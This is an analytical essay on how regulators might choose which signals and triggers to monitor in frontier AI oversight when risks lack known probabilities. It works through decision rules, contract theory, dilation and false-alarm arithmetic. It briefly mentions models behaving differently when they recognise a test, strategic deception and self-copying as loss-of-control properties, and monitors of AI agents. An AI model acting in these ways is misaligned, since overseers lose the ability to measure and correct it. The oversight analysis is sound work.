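# Choosing which signals to monitor in AI oversight when risks have no known probabilities

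## Signals, triggers and risks without probabilities

AI oversight means checking what AI systems can do, how people use them and what harm results, and stepping in when something looks wrong. The companies that build the systems share this work with outside testers and governments. None of them can check everything, so each has to choose what to measure and whether to commit in advance to a response if a result is bad.

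A regulator might be choosing between two plans for overseeing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Under the first, it commits to five rules, each requiring a developer to withhold a model that scores above a set mark on a particular test until the developer has added safeguards. Under the second, it collects two hundred measurements, many of them continuously, but doesn't commit to any particular response. The five rules cost little to run, and outsiders can check whether the regulator followed them. The two hundred measurements cover more ground but need more staff, and someone has to judge what worrying readings mean. The regulator could work out roughly what each plan would catch and cost if it knew how likely each kind of harm was, but it doesn't know this for the harms that worry people most.

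A signal is a quantity or event that an overseer measures because it may bear on a risk, such as the computing power used to train a model, a test score or a count of incidents. A threshold is the value of a signal at which something should change. A trigger combines a signal, a threshold and a response fixed in advance. A monitoring plan is the whole set of signals, thresholds and responses that an overseer adopts. Fine-grained monitoring means tracking many detailed signals, often without a fixed response to each, as in the two-hundred-signal plan.

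### From a reading to an effect

A developer might test how much a model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. If the score passes a threshold, the developer restricts access to the model, which should keep that help away from people who would misuse it. The test, the threshold, the decision to restrict access and the restriction itself can each fail.

The measurement may be poor. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of worrying AI behaviour on three criteria that apply to any such test: whether it measures the property in question rather than what the model memorised in training, whether it covers the whole of that property, and whether the results hold outside the experiment. None of the studies scored high on the last criterion. By the same reasoning, a score on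 written questions may reveal little about what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help. Developers may also tune a model to the test, and a model may behave differently when it can tell a test from ordinary use.

A company's safety policy may not set a threshold at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies that AI companies publish, and gave one company 0% for quantitative thresholds because its policy contained none. The company also got 0% for monitoring changes in the outside world, because all its signals concerned the abilities of models. Even a precise threshold rests on a judgement about how much risk people should tolerate, which no test result can settle. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) lists five tasks for risk-based regulators, taken from Julia Black and Robert Baldwin: identifying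 who or what is at risk, deciding what level of risk is tolerable, assessing the risk, sorting it into categories, and linking the categories to institutions and resources.

The response may be too vague to bind the developer. The company with no numerical thresholds promised to make its systems available "only to authorized users" in special use cases. The reviewers scored this promise 10%, partly because the policy doesn't define who counts as authorised. Such wording lets a developer decide what its promise requires after seeing a bad score.

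Even if the score is right, the threshold is sensible and the developer restricts access, the danger falls only if the people in question depended on that model. The restriction changes little if a rival has already released an equally capable model for anyone to download.

Overseers usually count two kinds of error: false alarms, where a trigger fires although the risk it stands for is absent, and misses, where the risk is present but no trigger fires. Bad measurements and badly placed thresholds cause both. If a trigger fires correctly but the response is ineffective, the harm still happens, yet an overseer who counts only false alarms and misses would rate the plan a success.

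### Who can see what

The developer has the most direct access, since it holds the model itself, its training records, internal test results and logs of customer use. An outside evaluator has only the access the developer grants, but can run tests that the developer did not think of or did not want to run. A regulator mostly reads what developers and evaluators write, along with incident reports and any other information it can legally demand.

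Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, describes the regulator's position as familiar, since regulated firms always know far more about their own activities than their overseers do. AI adds a difficulty because developers are still finding out what their systems can do. Even a regulator that obtained every file a developer holds would lack much of what it wants to know.

Developers also have reasons to gather less evidence of risk than they could. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that puts heavier duties on riskier AI systems, leaves much of the risk assessment to companies. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever reading of the word "risk" suits it. For instance, a company could claim that a harm absent from its data has a probability of zero, which would give it an incentive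 to collect very little data.

Incident reports partly avoid this problem, because victims and users can file them too. Uuk and colleagues recommend incident reporting but warn that in the most severe scenarios, nobody may be able to detect the incident, trace it to an AI system or recover from it. For such harms, a count of zero incidents is weak evidence of safety.

### Three states of knowledge

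A signal's value depends on how much people know about the harm behind it. The economist Frank Knight drew the standard distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual for anyone to form such a group. This is now called Knightian uncertainty.

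*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* borrows an example of known probabilities from an earlier writer. Some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, but the share that bursts is nearly constant, so the producer treats the loss as a cost, like labour or glass. Some AI errors are similarly regular. When a company's chatbot answers millions of customer questions, staff can check a random sample to estimate the share of wrong answers. Next month's share will probably be close to this month's unless the model or the customers change, so an overseer can set a threshold for it with some confidence.

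A probability depends on what counts as one event. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past, that rain will fall for about 40% of the day (so some rain is close to certain), or that rain will certainly fall over about 40% of the area. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not specify what counts as one event. The chance that a given conversation with an AI system causes harm is usually small, but the chance that at least one conversation causes harm during the year is much larger.

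If each of *n* conversations independently causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose *p* is one in ten million and there are fifty million conversations a year (both numbers are invented for illustration). The chance of harm is then 0.00001% for a single conversation and above 99% for the year. A trigger set at one harm per million conversations would practically never fire on this system, while a trigger set at any harm within a year would fire almost every year. Gasiola and colleagues suggest asking companies for estimates under several definitions of the event, which at least makes it harder for them to pick a flattering definition.

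Loss of control is an AI example of Knightian uncertainty, because people can describe the outcome but cannot give it a well-founded probability. Uuk and colleagues define it as a state in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. They sorted the evidence under eight properties that might contribute to it, such as strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself without help. They found only two studies on self-copying, and the results conflicted. Overall, they judge loss of control "weakly plausible", which they say is a grade of the strength and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. The evidence covers models released up to mid-2025, so it is already old. More research may not produce a probability either, since they suspect that no one could responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous properties.

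An overseer could still write down a number, and Knight agreed that people do this all the time. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory estimates the outcome and can express his confidence in that estimate as a fraction. Knight objected that there is no set of similar cases to check that fraction against. He granted that the boundary between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty is one of degree, and that the distinction makes no practical difference to someone facing a single isolated decision. The second point matters for catastrophes, because an overseer cannot pool them with thousands of others as the champagne maker pools bottles. It may have to act on an estimate even when there are no similar cases to check it against.

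Reasonable people will estimate the same risk differently. As Gasiola and colleagues note, a statistician who relies only on observed frequencies may give a harm that has never happened a probability of zero. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior belief and updates it, will give it a probability above zero, and a cautious regulator may use the top of the plausible range. When there are no cases on record, the estimate depends largely on the method chosen. Formal decision rules allow people to choose a plan without first agreeing on a single estimate.

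In the remaining state of knowledge, nobody has described the outcome. Knight mentions this state in passing, as "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that one can hardly call them errors of judgement. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) build their whole analysis on it in *Dark Speculation*. They divide catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not yet observed, and those that "God alone knows". They compare frontier AI with medicine, where a drug regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to find it. Medicine took more than a century to build the shared vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such cases. They argue that for frontier AI, the list of things to count is itself incomplete.

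Nobody can give a current example of an AI risk that no one has imagined, because naming it would require imagining it, so the best available substitute is a past case. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2022 report in which MegaSyn, an AI model that designs molecules, generated a range of toxic compounds, including the nerve agent VX. An overseer who drew up a monitoring plan for drug-design software a few years earlier might well have included signals for faulty predictions and leaked patient data, but none for the design of toxic compounds.

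An overseer cannot choose a signal for an outcome no one has thought of, and can only hope that a signal chosen for another reason will change in response. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, is of limited help because the testers have to think up the prompts and the hazards themselves. Incident counts cover only past events, so relying on them invites what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing worse can happen than what already has.

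Carpenter and colleagues propose writing detailed scenarios so that fewer risks go unimagined. They follow the example of an American programme that asks insurers to estimate losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. In "dark speculation", teams would write AI scenarios in comparable detail, insurance underwriters would estimate a probability and a loss for each, and the cycle would repeat. In one of the scenarios Carpenter and colleagues wrote themselves, a terrorist uses a molecule-designing model and later gains access to a laboratory. Such a scenario can inform a monitoring plan fairly directly, since the developer could log suspicious queries but only the laboratory could notice the intruder. The underwriters' probabilities would still be estimates in Knight's sense, though, and Carpenter and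 colleagues accept that the process cannot remove deep ambiguity.

### Whether ignorance favours fewer signals or more

People who accept all of this still draw opposite conclusions about how much to watch.

The best-known case for using a few blunt triggers comes from bank regulation. The Bank of England's *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) summarises a paper by two of its officials, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros. They argued that the information complex rules require is expensive to gather, that such rules predict badly because they fit past data too closely, and that they lead people to focus on satisfying the rules. They summed this up as "you do not fight complexity with complexity". Curry (2012) quotes their reasoning that policy can respond to every small change when probabilities are known, but should be less finely tuned under uncertainty. For AI, this would favour the five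 triggers, which a regulator can explain, check and enforce without claiming to understand the whole system.

Haldane also wanted supervision to rely more on judgement, with more experienced supervisors working from a smaller rulebook. So the argument applies most strongly to binding rules and much less to exploratory monitoring.

The case for monitoring more signals starts with the outcomes nobody has imagined. Anyone who picks five triggers has to guess which five things will go wrong, and the analysis in *Dark Speculation* gives little reason to trust that guess. Uuk and colleagues draw a similar lesson from thin evidence about grave harms. They want sustained investment in the capacity to evaluate AI systems, including monitoring after release, and neither alarm nor dismissal in the meantime. *Policymaking under uncertainty*, an economics article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago,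 describes policies that avoid large losses in every relevant scenario, however likely each may be. Early work on such policies seemed to show that an uncertain central bank should react more aggressively to news that it was about to miss its target, contrary to older advice to move gradually. That result concerns how strongly to react and doesn't settle how many signals to monitor, but it casts some doubt on the idea that we should respond to little because we know little.

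Monitoring more signals requires more staff, because a signal protects no one if nobody has time to read it. Howell reported in 2024 that American officials had already found a shortage of staff with the skills to oversee AI, since regulators and developers compete for the same experts.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) doubts that either plan can do what its supporters hope. She argues that rules built on risk management cannot prevent harms that no one could have known about beforehand, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She would put more effort into redress and insurance. This looks reasonable for harms that are limited in size and happen often enough for an insurer to pool them, but much weaker for loss of control, which may be irreversible and for which compensation would do little.

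A regulator can monitor two hundred signals and commit to acting on five of them, which resolves part of the disagreement over whether to use few triggers or many signals. It is still unclear whether the other 195 would reveal harms that the five miss, or would mostly add cost, false alarms and more numbers for companies to game. To answer that, the regulator needs a way to rank monitoring plans when the probabilities are unknown.

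## Comparing monitoring plans without probabilities

The regulator can start with a table of losses that has a row for each monitoring plan and a column for each scenario, or way that events might turn out. Each cell holds the loss the regulator would suffer if it adopted that plan and that scenario occurred. The regulator can fill in the table without knowing how likely any scenario is.

The table below simplifies the choice between five rules and two hundred measurements. Harm comes either by a route the regulator foresaw or by one it did not. The numbers are fictional and combine the damage with the cost of monitoring.

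| Plan | Harm by a foreseen route | Harm by an unforeseen route |
|---|---|---|
| Few triggers | 40 | 70 |
| Many signals | 10 | 75 |

The plan with many signals does far better against a foreseen harm, because the regulator has tuned the signals to it. Neither plan does well against an unforeseen harm. Many signals do slightly worse there, assuming they cost more to run and keep staff busy with readings unrelated to the harm. The comparison depends heavily on this assumption, because if the 75 were a 69, many signals would have the lower loss in both columns and the regulator could choose them without any further rule.

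### The worst case and the greatest regret

Under the worst-case rule, the regulator finds the greatest loss in each row and chooses the plan for which that loss is smallest. If *L*(*a*, *s*) is the loss from plan *a* in scenario *s*, it chooses the plan with the smallest value of

max over *s* of *L*(*a*, *s*).

The greatest loss is 70 with few triggers and 75 with many signals, so the regulator adopts few triggers. This rule of minimizing the greatest loss comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes his view that it "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution" when prior probabilities don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them.

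The worst-case rule only requires the regulator to rank the outcomes by how bad they are, but it doesn't use most of the table. The regulator could change the 40 to 69 and would still choose few triggers, because the comparison doesn't include the foreseen route.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested looking at regret instead. The regret of a plan in a scenario is the gap between its loss and the loss from the best plan for that scenario:

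*R*(*a*, *s*) = *L*(*a*, *s*) − min over *b* of *L*(*b*, *s*).

The regulator then chooses the plan whose greatest regret is smallest. If harm comes by the foreseen route, the few-triggers plan loses 40 and the many-signals plan loses 10, so the few-triggers plan has a regret of 30. If harm comes by the unforeseen route, the many-signals plan loses 75 and the few-triggers plan loses 70, so the many-signals plan has a regret of 5. Each plan has zero regret in the scenario where it loses less, so these are their greatest regrets, and the regulator chooses the many-signals plan.

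The two rules disagree because regret leaves out damage that no available plan could prevent. Suppose that 65 points of the loss in the unforeseen column would occur whatever the regulator did. That column still determines the choice under the worst-case rule, although the regulator can change very little there, whereas the 65 points cancel under minimax regret. Minimax regret seems to me to handle unavoidable damage better, but it requires the regulator to measure differences between losses as well as rank them.

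If the unforeseen route could lead to something irreversible, for instance, a gap of 5 may badly understate what is at stake.

Minimax regret also has a drawback, which is that the choice between two plans can depend on a third that the regulator has no intention of adopting. Suppose someone proposes a plan under which staff drop most routine tests and search for new kinds of harm. Its loss would be 90 if harm came by the foreseen route and 40 if it came by the unforeseen one. The lowest achievable loss in the unforeseen column is now 40, so the greatest regret of many signals rises from 5 to 35. The greatest regret of few triggers stays at 30, and that of the search plan is 80, so the regulator would now choose few triggers. This change is partly reasonable, because the proposal shows that more of the unforeseen damage was avoidable than the regulator had thought. But it also means that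 a company could influence the choice by proposing a plan that has no chance of being adopted.

### Using a range of probabilities

Both rules ignore whatever the regulator does know about likelihood. If it could give the unforeseen route a single probability *p*, it would compare expected losses, meaning the losses weighted by their probabilities:

Few triggers: 40(1 − *p*) + 70*p* = 40 + 30*p*

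Many signals: 10(1 − *p*) + 75*p* = 10 + 65*p*

Using few triggers has the lower expected loss only when 35*p* is greater than 30, so *p* must exceed 6/7, or about 0.86. To prefer few triggers, the regulator would have to be quite sure that harm would come by a route it had not foreseen.

Often the evidence supports a range of values for *p* and no single one. A set of probabilities contains all the assignments that the evidence leaves open. Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose paper appeared in a journal in 1989, gave the standard rule for using such a set. In terms of losses, the regulator works out each plan's expected loss under every probability *P* in the set *C*, takes the highest, and chooses the plan with the smallest value of

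max over *P* in *C* of *E*ₚ[*L*(*a*)].

Suppose the evidence puts *p* between 0.2 and 0.9. Both plans' expected losses rise with *p*, so they are highest at 0.9, where they are 67 for few triggers and 68.5 for many signals. The regulator chooses few triggers because its highest expected loss is lower. If better evidence lowers the top of the range to 0.6, the highest expected losses become 58 and 49, and the regulator chooses many signals.

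| Rule | Few triggers | Many signals | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 70 | 75 | Few triggers |
| Minimax regret | 30 | 5 | Many signals |
| Worst expected loss, *p* from 0.2 to 0.9 | 67 | 68.5 | Few triggers |
| Worst expected loss, *p* from 0.2 to 0.6 | 58 | 49 | Many signals |

The rule reduces to ordinary expected loss when the set contains one probability, and gives the same answer as the worst-case rule when the set contains every probability from 0 to 1. For sets in between, the regulator's caution depends on how much it knows.

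Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mix. A person wins $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability fits these choices. Preferring to bet on black from urn A implies that black has a probability below one half in urn B, and the same reasoning puts red below one half too, but the two probabilities must add up to one. Gilboa and Schmeidler propose that people have too little information about urn B to form one probability, so they consider several and judge each bet by the one least favourable to it.

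Their theorem identifies the conditions under which a person chooses in this way. Most come from standard theory, such as the conditions that preferences are consistent and that an option at least as good in every scenario is at least as good overall. Two conditions are distinctive. *Certainty-independence* means that if someone prefers one option to another, the preference stays the same when each option is mixed, by a chance device, with the same guaranteed outcome. Standard theory requires this for mixtures with any option, including uncertain ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler relax the requirement because uncertain options can offset each other. *Uncertainty aversion* means that someone who is indifferent between two options never considers a mixture of them worse than either. In Ellsberg's case, a person can toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or red from urn B, which gives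 an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

Anyone whose choices meet all the conditions ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, their choices determine the set uniquely. The theorem doesn't show that a regulator ought to meet the conditions. Because the set is inferred from choices, a wide set may reflect a cautious temperament as much as thin evidence. A regulator that wants to justify its set to others has to build it from evidence, and the theorem gives no method for that.

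The rule can also give too much weight to one end of the range. With *p* between 0.2 and 0.9, few triggers do better than many signals by 1.5 points at the top of the range but worse by 23 at the bottom (46 against 23). A regulator could instead apply regret to the whole range of probabilities. The greatest expected shortfall would then be 23 points for few triggers and 1.5 for many signals, so the regulator would choose many signals.

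### Whether one probability is always available

A Bayesian would object that the regulator never needed a range. Savage gave the standard defence of this view in his 1954 book, which also discusses minimax regret. He showed that a person whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if each event had a single probability. This objection is quite uncomfortable for the regulator in the example, because adopting few triggers amounts to acting as if *p* were above 6/7. If the regulator doesn't believe *p* is that high, it should explain why it acts as though it did.

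Ellsberg's urns partly answer the objection, since the preference for urn A seems reasonable to many people even though it breaks Savage's conditions. A committed Bayesian can reply that the preference is a common mistake. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024) addresses the objection more directly in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*. He holds that Knightian uncertainty is real, contrary to a standard view in economics, and that it may bear on artificial intelligence. He quotes John Maynard Keynes, who wrote of matters with "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

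Keynes's phrase helps to separate the Bayesian's claim from Sunstein's. The Bayesian is right that the regulator can always produce a number, for instance by asking itself which bets it would accept. Sunstein's point still holds, because being able to produce a number doesn't give anyone grounds to prefer it to a rather different one. This matters more for a public body than for a private gambler, because a regulator has to defend its plan to companies and courts. Citing the odds at which it would have bet is a poor defence when equally informed people would have bet at other odds.

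The regulator can often avoid this dispute because it only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 6/7. If its advisers' estimates run from 0.2 to 0.6, a Bayesian with any of those estimates would choose many signals, and so would a regulator that used the whole range. The dispute affects the choice only when the range crosses 6/7, so it makes sense to calculate this switching point before spending money on better estimates.

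A regulator can accept Knightian uncertainty without adopting the worst-case rule, and Sunstein names three circumstances in which eliminating the worst case causes serious problems. First, it may impose high risks and costs, as when the regulator gives up 30 points on the foreseen route to save 5 on the unforeseen one. Second, it may eliminate large benefits, which he calls potential "miracles". These are easy to overlook in a table of losses. For example, a trigger that keeps a dangerous model off the market might also hold back a medical discovery. Third, it may create new risks that are themselves uncertain. If a regulator blocks a closely monitored model, users might move to one that nobody monitors, and the regulator may have no good probability for that either.

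### Contracts with few payment levels

The economist Truman Bewley used sets of probabilities more strictly. On his account, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. If *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.6, many signals pass this test. If *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.9, neither plan is better under every probability, so the regulator cannot rank them. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that people keep doing what they already do unless they prefer an alternative. Two regulators with the same evidence could then keep different plans only because they started with different ones.

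In *Knightian uncertainty and moral hazard*, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2011) applied Bewley's account to incentives. In their model, a principal (such as an employer) pays an agent (such as a worker) whose beliefs are imprecise. They give conditions under which the only optimal contract is a flat payment plus a fixed bonus, which the agent receives for some levels of output and not for others.

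An earlier version of the model, in Rigotti (2001), in *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model*, shows why finer payments can be wasteful. Suppose output can be poor, good or excellent. A worker who makes an effort believes that he has at least a 60% chance of doing better than poor, and at least a 10% chance of excellent output. If the employer pays a bonus of 10 for anything better than poor, the worker can count on an expected bonus of 6. Now suppose that the employer pays 5 for good output and 15 for excellent. In the least favourable case, the worker has a 50% chance of the small bonus and a 10% chance of the large one, so he can count on only 4. An employer who thinks good and excellent output each have a probability of 35% expects to pay 7 under either scheme. By splitting the bonus, it gets a weaker incentive for the same money. (The figures are fictional, but the reasoning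 is Rigotti's.)

Lopomo and colleagues prove the result for an agent with linear utility, who cares only about the average payment, and extend it to utility with limited curvature. Rigotti assumes finitely many output levels, linear utility for both parties, and a principal whose single probability for each outcome lies strictly inside the agent's range. The agent's set of probabilities must also be defined by lower bounds on the probabilities of events. If the agent can choose among *M* levels of effort, the best contract may need up to *M* different payments unless further conditions hold on how effort affects output.

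Inertia also matters because without it, the principal cannot get the agent to make a demanding effort if some probability in the agent's set for that effort also appears in the set for a less demanding one. Rigotti points out that such overlaps are natural, for instance when a worker who does little has only a vague idea of the result and one who works hard has a more precise one. With inertia, the principal can sometimes succeed anyway, because the less demanding effort only has to fail to be clearly better than turning down the contract.

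This result concerns how many different consequences follow from a measured output, not how many things to measure. A regulator could still read it as support for triggers, since a contract with two payment levels resembles a rule with one threshold. Suppose the regulator tied quick approval of new models to a developer's safety score. If developers were unsure how safety work affected the score, one pass mark might motivate them better than a series of small rewards. But it may take a lot of measurement to determine which side of the threshold an output belongs on.

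Lopomo and colleagues also assume that the principal knows more precisely than the agent how effort affects outcomes, as Dumav and Khan (2018) note in *Moral Hazard with Non-Additive Uncertainty*. This assumption does not fit most AI oversight, because a regulator usually knows less than the developer. It would fit better if a government testing body had seen hundreds of models and was dealing with a new company that had built one. Dumav and Khan find conditions under which a two-level contract can induce a chosen effort whichever party knows more, and they cover Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule as well as Bewley's. They show that such a contract works but leave open whether a different contract would induce the same effort more cheaply.

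*Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a principal who does not know what the agent believes and judges each contract by its worst result over a wide range of possible beliefs. Under broad conditions, the best contracts are linear, so pay changes in proportion to output. These contracts are also simple, but they have no threshold. A regulator that doesn't know what developers believe about their own systems should therefore be wary of citing contract theory in favour of a single pass mark.

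In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that rules which try to anticipate every contingency are inherently limited, because small changes can spread unpredictably in AI, as in other complex systems. This objection to finely divided rules does not depend on incentives. They see a place for open-ended standards that leave regulators some discretion, which is closer to Haldane's case for judgement in bank supervision than to a short list of fixed triggers.

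### When another signal helps

So far the regulator has chosen between whole plans. It might also ask whether to add one more signal before it decides. With a single probability for each event, the answer is reassuring: a free signal never raises expected loss. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, credit this result to Frank Ramsey and to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. The reasoning is short. After each possible reading, the regulator can still take the action it would have taken without the signal, and it changes course only if another action now has a lower expected loss. In symbols,

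*E*[min over *a* of *E*(*L*(*a*) | signal)] ≤ min over *a* of *E*[*L*(*a*)].

A study is worth nothing to the regulator if no result would change its choice of plan. Suppose the regulator puts *p* at 0.5, which makes the expected loss 55 for few triggers and 42.5 for many signals. It can first order a study that predicts the route by which harm will come and is right 80% of the time. If the study predicts the unforeseen route, *p* rises to 0.8. That is still below 6/7, the point above which the regulator would switch to few triggers, so it chooses many signals whatever the study finds, and the study has no value. If a study that is right 90% of the time predicted the unforeseen route, *p* would rise to 0.9, and the regulator would switch to few triggers and reduce its expected loss by 1.5 points. The study would predict that route half the time, so it is worth 0.75 points.

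Waiting for a signal can be harmful even if the signal is free to collect. Kolt and colleagues argue that in complex systems the case for strong intervention may weaken over time, even as information improves, because harm may by then have spread too far to contain. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone has complete information.

When uncertainty is represented by a set of probabilities, even a free and immediate signal can increase it. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) studies cases of this, called dilation, in which the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the observation turns out to be.

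Two coins are enough to produce it. One is fair. The other lands heads with an unknown probability *q*, which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone tosses both out of sight and reveals only whether they matched. Before the report, the fair coin had a probability of 0.5 of showing heads. If the coins matched, they either both landed heads, with probability 0.5*q*, or both landed tails, with probability 0.5(1 − *q*). The probability that the fair coin shows heads is therefore

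0.5*q* / [0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)] = *q*.

If they did not match, it is 1 − *q*. Either way, the probability of the fair coin's result has gone from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.1 to 0.9, the same range as the other coin's bias.

The same arithmetic applies to a detector of unknown accuracy. Suppose a regulator knows from long records that half of all models of a certain type have a dangerous flaw. A new automated checker reports whether a model has it. The checker is equally accurate for flawed and sound models, but its accuracy *q* could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. It could be below 0.5 because the checker may be responding to a feature that is more common in sound models. The probability that a model is flawed is *q* if the checker reports a flaw and 1 − *q* if it reports none. Either report therefore widens the regulator's estimate from 0.5 to a range from 0.1 to 0.9.

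This can change the regulator's decision. Suppose releasing a flawed model causes a loss of 100, releasing a sound one causes no loss, and withholding either causes a loss of 60. Without the checker, release has an expected loss of 50, so the regulator allows it. Whichever report the regulator receives, the worst expected loss from release rises to 90, so it withholds the model and takes the loss of 60. A regulator that foresaw this would accept an extra loss of up to 10 to avoid seeing a free signal. Wasserman and Seidenfeld describe this conflict with Good's result.

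The regulator can avoid this problem by choosing its response to each possible report in advance and judging the plan as a whole. Always releasing the model gives an expected loss of 50 for every value of *q*. Withholding it only when the checker reports a flaw gives an expected loss of 30 + 50(1 − *q*), which could be as high as 75. Always withholding it gives an expected loss of 60. The best commitment is to release the model whatever the checker reports, which leaves the regulator no worse off than if the checker did not exist.

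Such a commitment may be hard to keep. Once the checker reports a dangerous flaw, the same cautious rule that led the regulator to ignore the checker favours withholding the model, and the public would probably agree. The regulator can still record the reports it leaves out of its decisions and compare them with what people later discover about the models, to narrow the range for *q*. If the evidence puts *q* between 0.7 and 0.9, withholding only the models that the checker flags has a worst expected loss of 45, which is better than ignoring the checker. The two policies break even at an accuracy of 0.6, so if *q* could still be lower than that, acting on the checker's warnings gives the regulator a worse guarantee than ignoring them.

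## What each added signal does to misses and false alarms

The automated checker in the last example was equally accurate for flawed and sound models. Most signals are more accurate for one than the other, and an overseer can shift accuracy from one to the other by moving the threshold.

Suppose a test gives every model a danger score. The scores of sound models form a bell curve centred on 0, and the scores of dangerous models form a curve of the same width centred on a higher value, *d*. The unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of a curve's width. The trigger fires when a score is above the threshold *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

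false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

miss rate = Φ(*t* − *d*).

The table shows both rates for a test with *d* = 2.58. (This test is fictional, as are the other worked examples below.)

| Threshold | Sound models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 17% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 40% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 70% |
| 3.48 | 0.025% | 82% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. To reduce both, the overseer needs a better test (one with a larger *d*) or information from another signal.

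### Five signals and two hundred

Another signal also brings its own false alarms. If each of *n* independent signals has a probability *a* of a false alarm in a given period, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

At *a* = 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a period is 4.9% with 5 signals and 86.6% with 200. If the period is a month, a regulator with 5 signals gets a false alarm in about one month out of twenty, and one with 200 gets at least one false alarm a month in more than ten months of the year.

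With that many false alarms, an alarm carries little information. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that only one signal in either plan responds to the danger. With 5 signals, the regulator flags about 6 of the dangerous models and 49 of the sound ones, so roughly one flagged model in nine is dangerous. With 200 signals, it flags about 9 of the 10 dangerous models but also 857 of the sound ones, so a flagged model is barely more likely to be dangerous than one picked at random.

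The regulator can tighten the thresholds to compensate. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at some level *A*, it has to reduce the rate for each signal to

1 − (1 − *A*)^(1/*n*).

For 200 signals to give no more false alarms than 5 did, each signal's false-alarm rate has to fall from 1% to about 0.025%. In the test above, that requires raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.48, so the test misses 82% of dangerous models instead of 40%.

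The loss is smaller if a danger leaves several traces. Five independent signals that each catch 18% of cases together catch about 64%, slightly more than one signal caught at the looser threshold. So a plan with 200 strict signals can work well for dangers that many signals track, but it does badly with a danger that only one tracks. The calculation also assumes that the regulator knows where each curve lies. A regulator that sets 200 thresholds from a few past incidents will fit some of them to coincidences.

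An overseer that reads the same signal repeatedly can let evidence build up before it acts. It then pays for a lower false-alarm rate partly in time. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work out this delay for automated monitors that watch AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as produce answers. If the monitors take a reading every Δ seconds, the expected delay before they detect a violation is

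Δ/2 + Δ log(1/*α*)/*D*,

where *α* is the false-alarm level that the operator tolerates and *D* measures how much each reading reveals. Tightening *α* from 1% to 0.025% makes the second term 80% larger. In one of their examples, a trading agent is drifting towards a limit on its leverage and will reach it in 20 seconds. Monitors that check every 0.1 seconds detect the drift after about 3.5 seconds, but monitors that check every 30 seconds detect it far too late, however good each reading is.

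Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, also argue that monitoring cannot prevent an irreversible action that is complete as soon as it starts, such as issuing a payment. This follows almost directly from their assumption that monitoring doesn't affect how often such actions occur. More usefully, they suggest that the operator take away the agent's ability to make payments, or delay each payment to give the monitors time to work.

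### Combining three signals

The regulator also has to decide how many signals must fire before it acts. Suppose three independent signals each catch 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 1% of sound ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Sound models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 60% | 1% |
| Any one of three fires | 93.6% | 3% |
| At least two of three fire | 64.8% | 0.03% |
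| All three fire | 21.6% | 0.0001% |

Under the any-one rule, the regulator misses a dangerous model only if all three signals miss it, which has a probability of 0.4³, or 6.4%. Under the two-of-three rule, it catches the model if exactly two signals fire (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%) or all three do (0.6³ = 21.6%), for a total of 64.8%. This is slightly higher than the 60% for a single signal, and the rule produces about a thirtieth of the false alarms.

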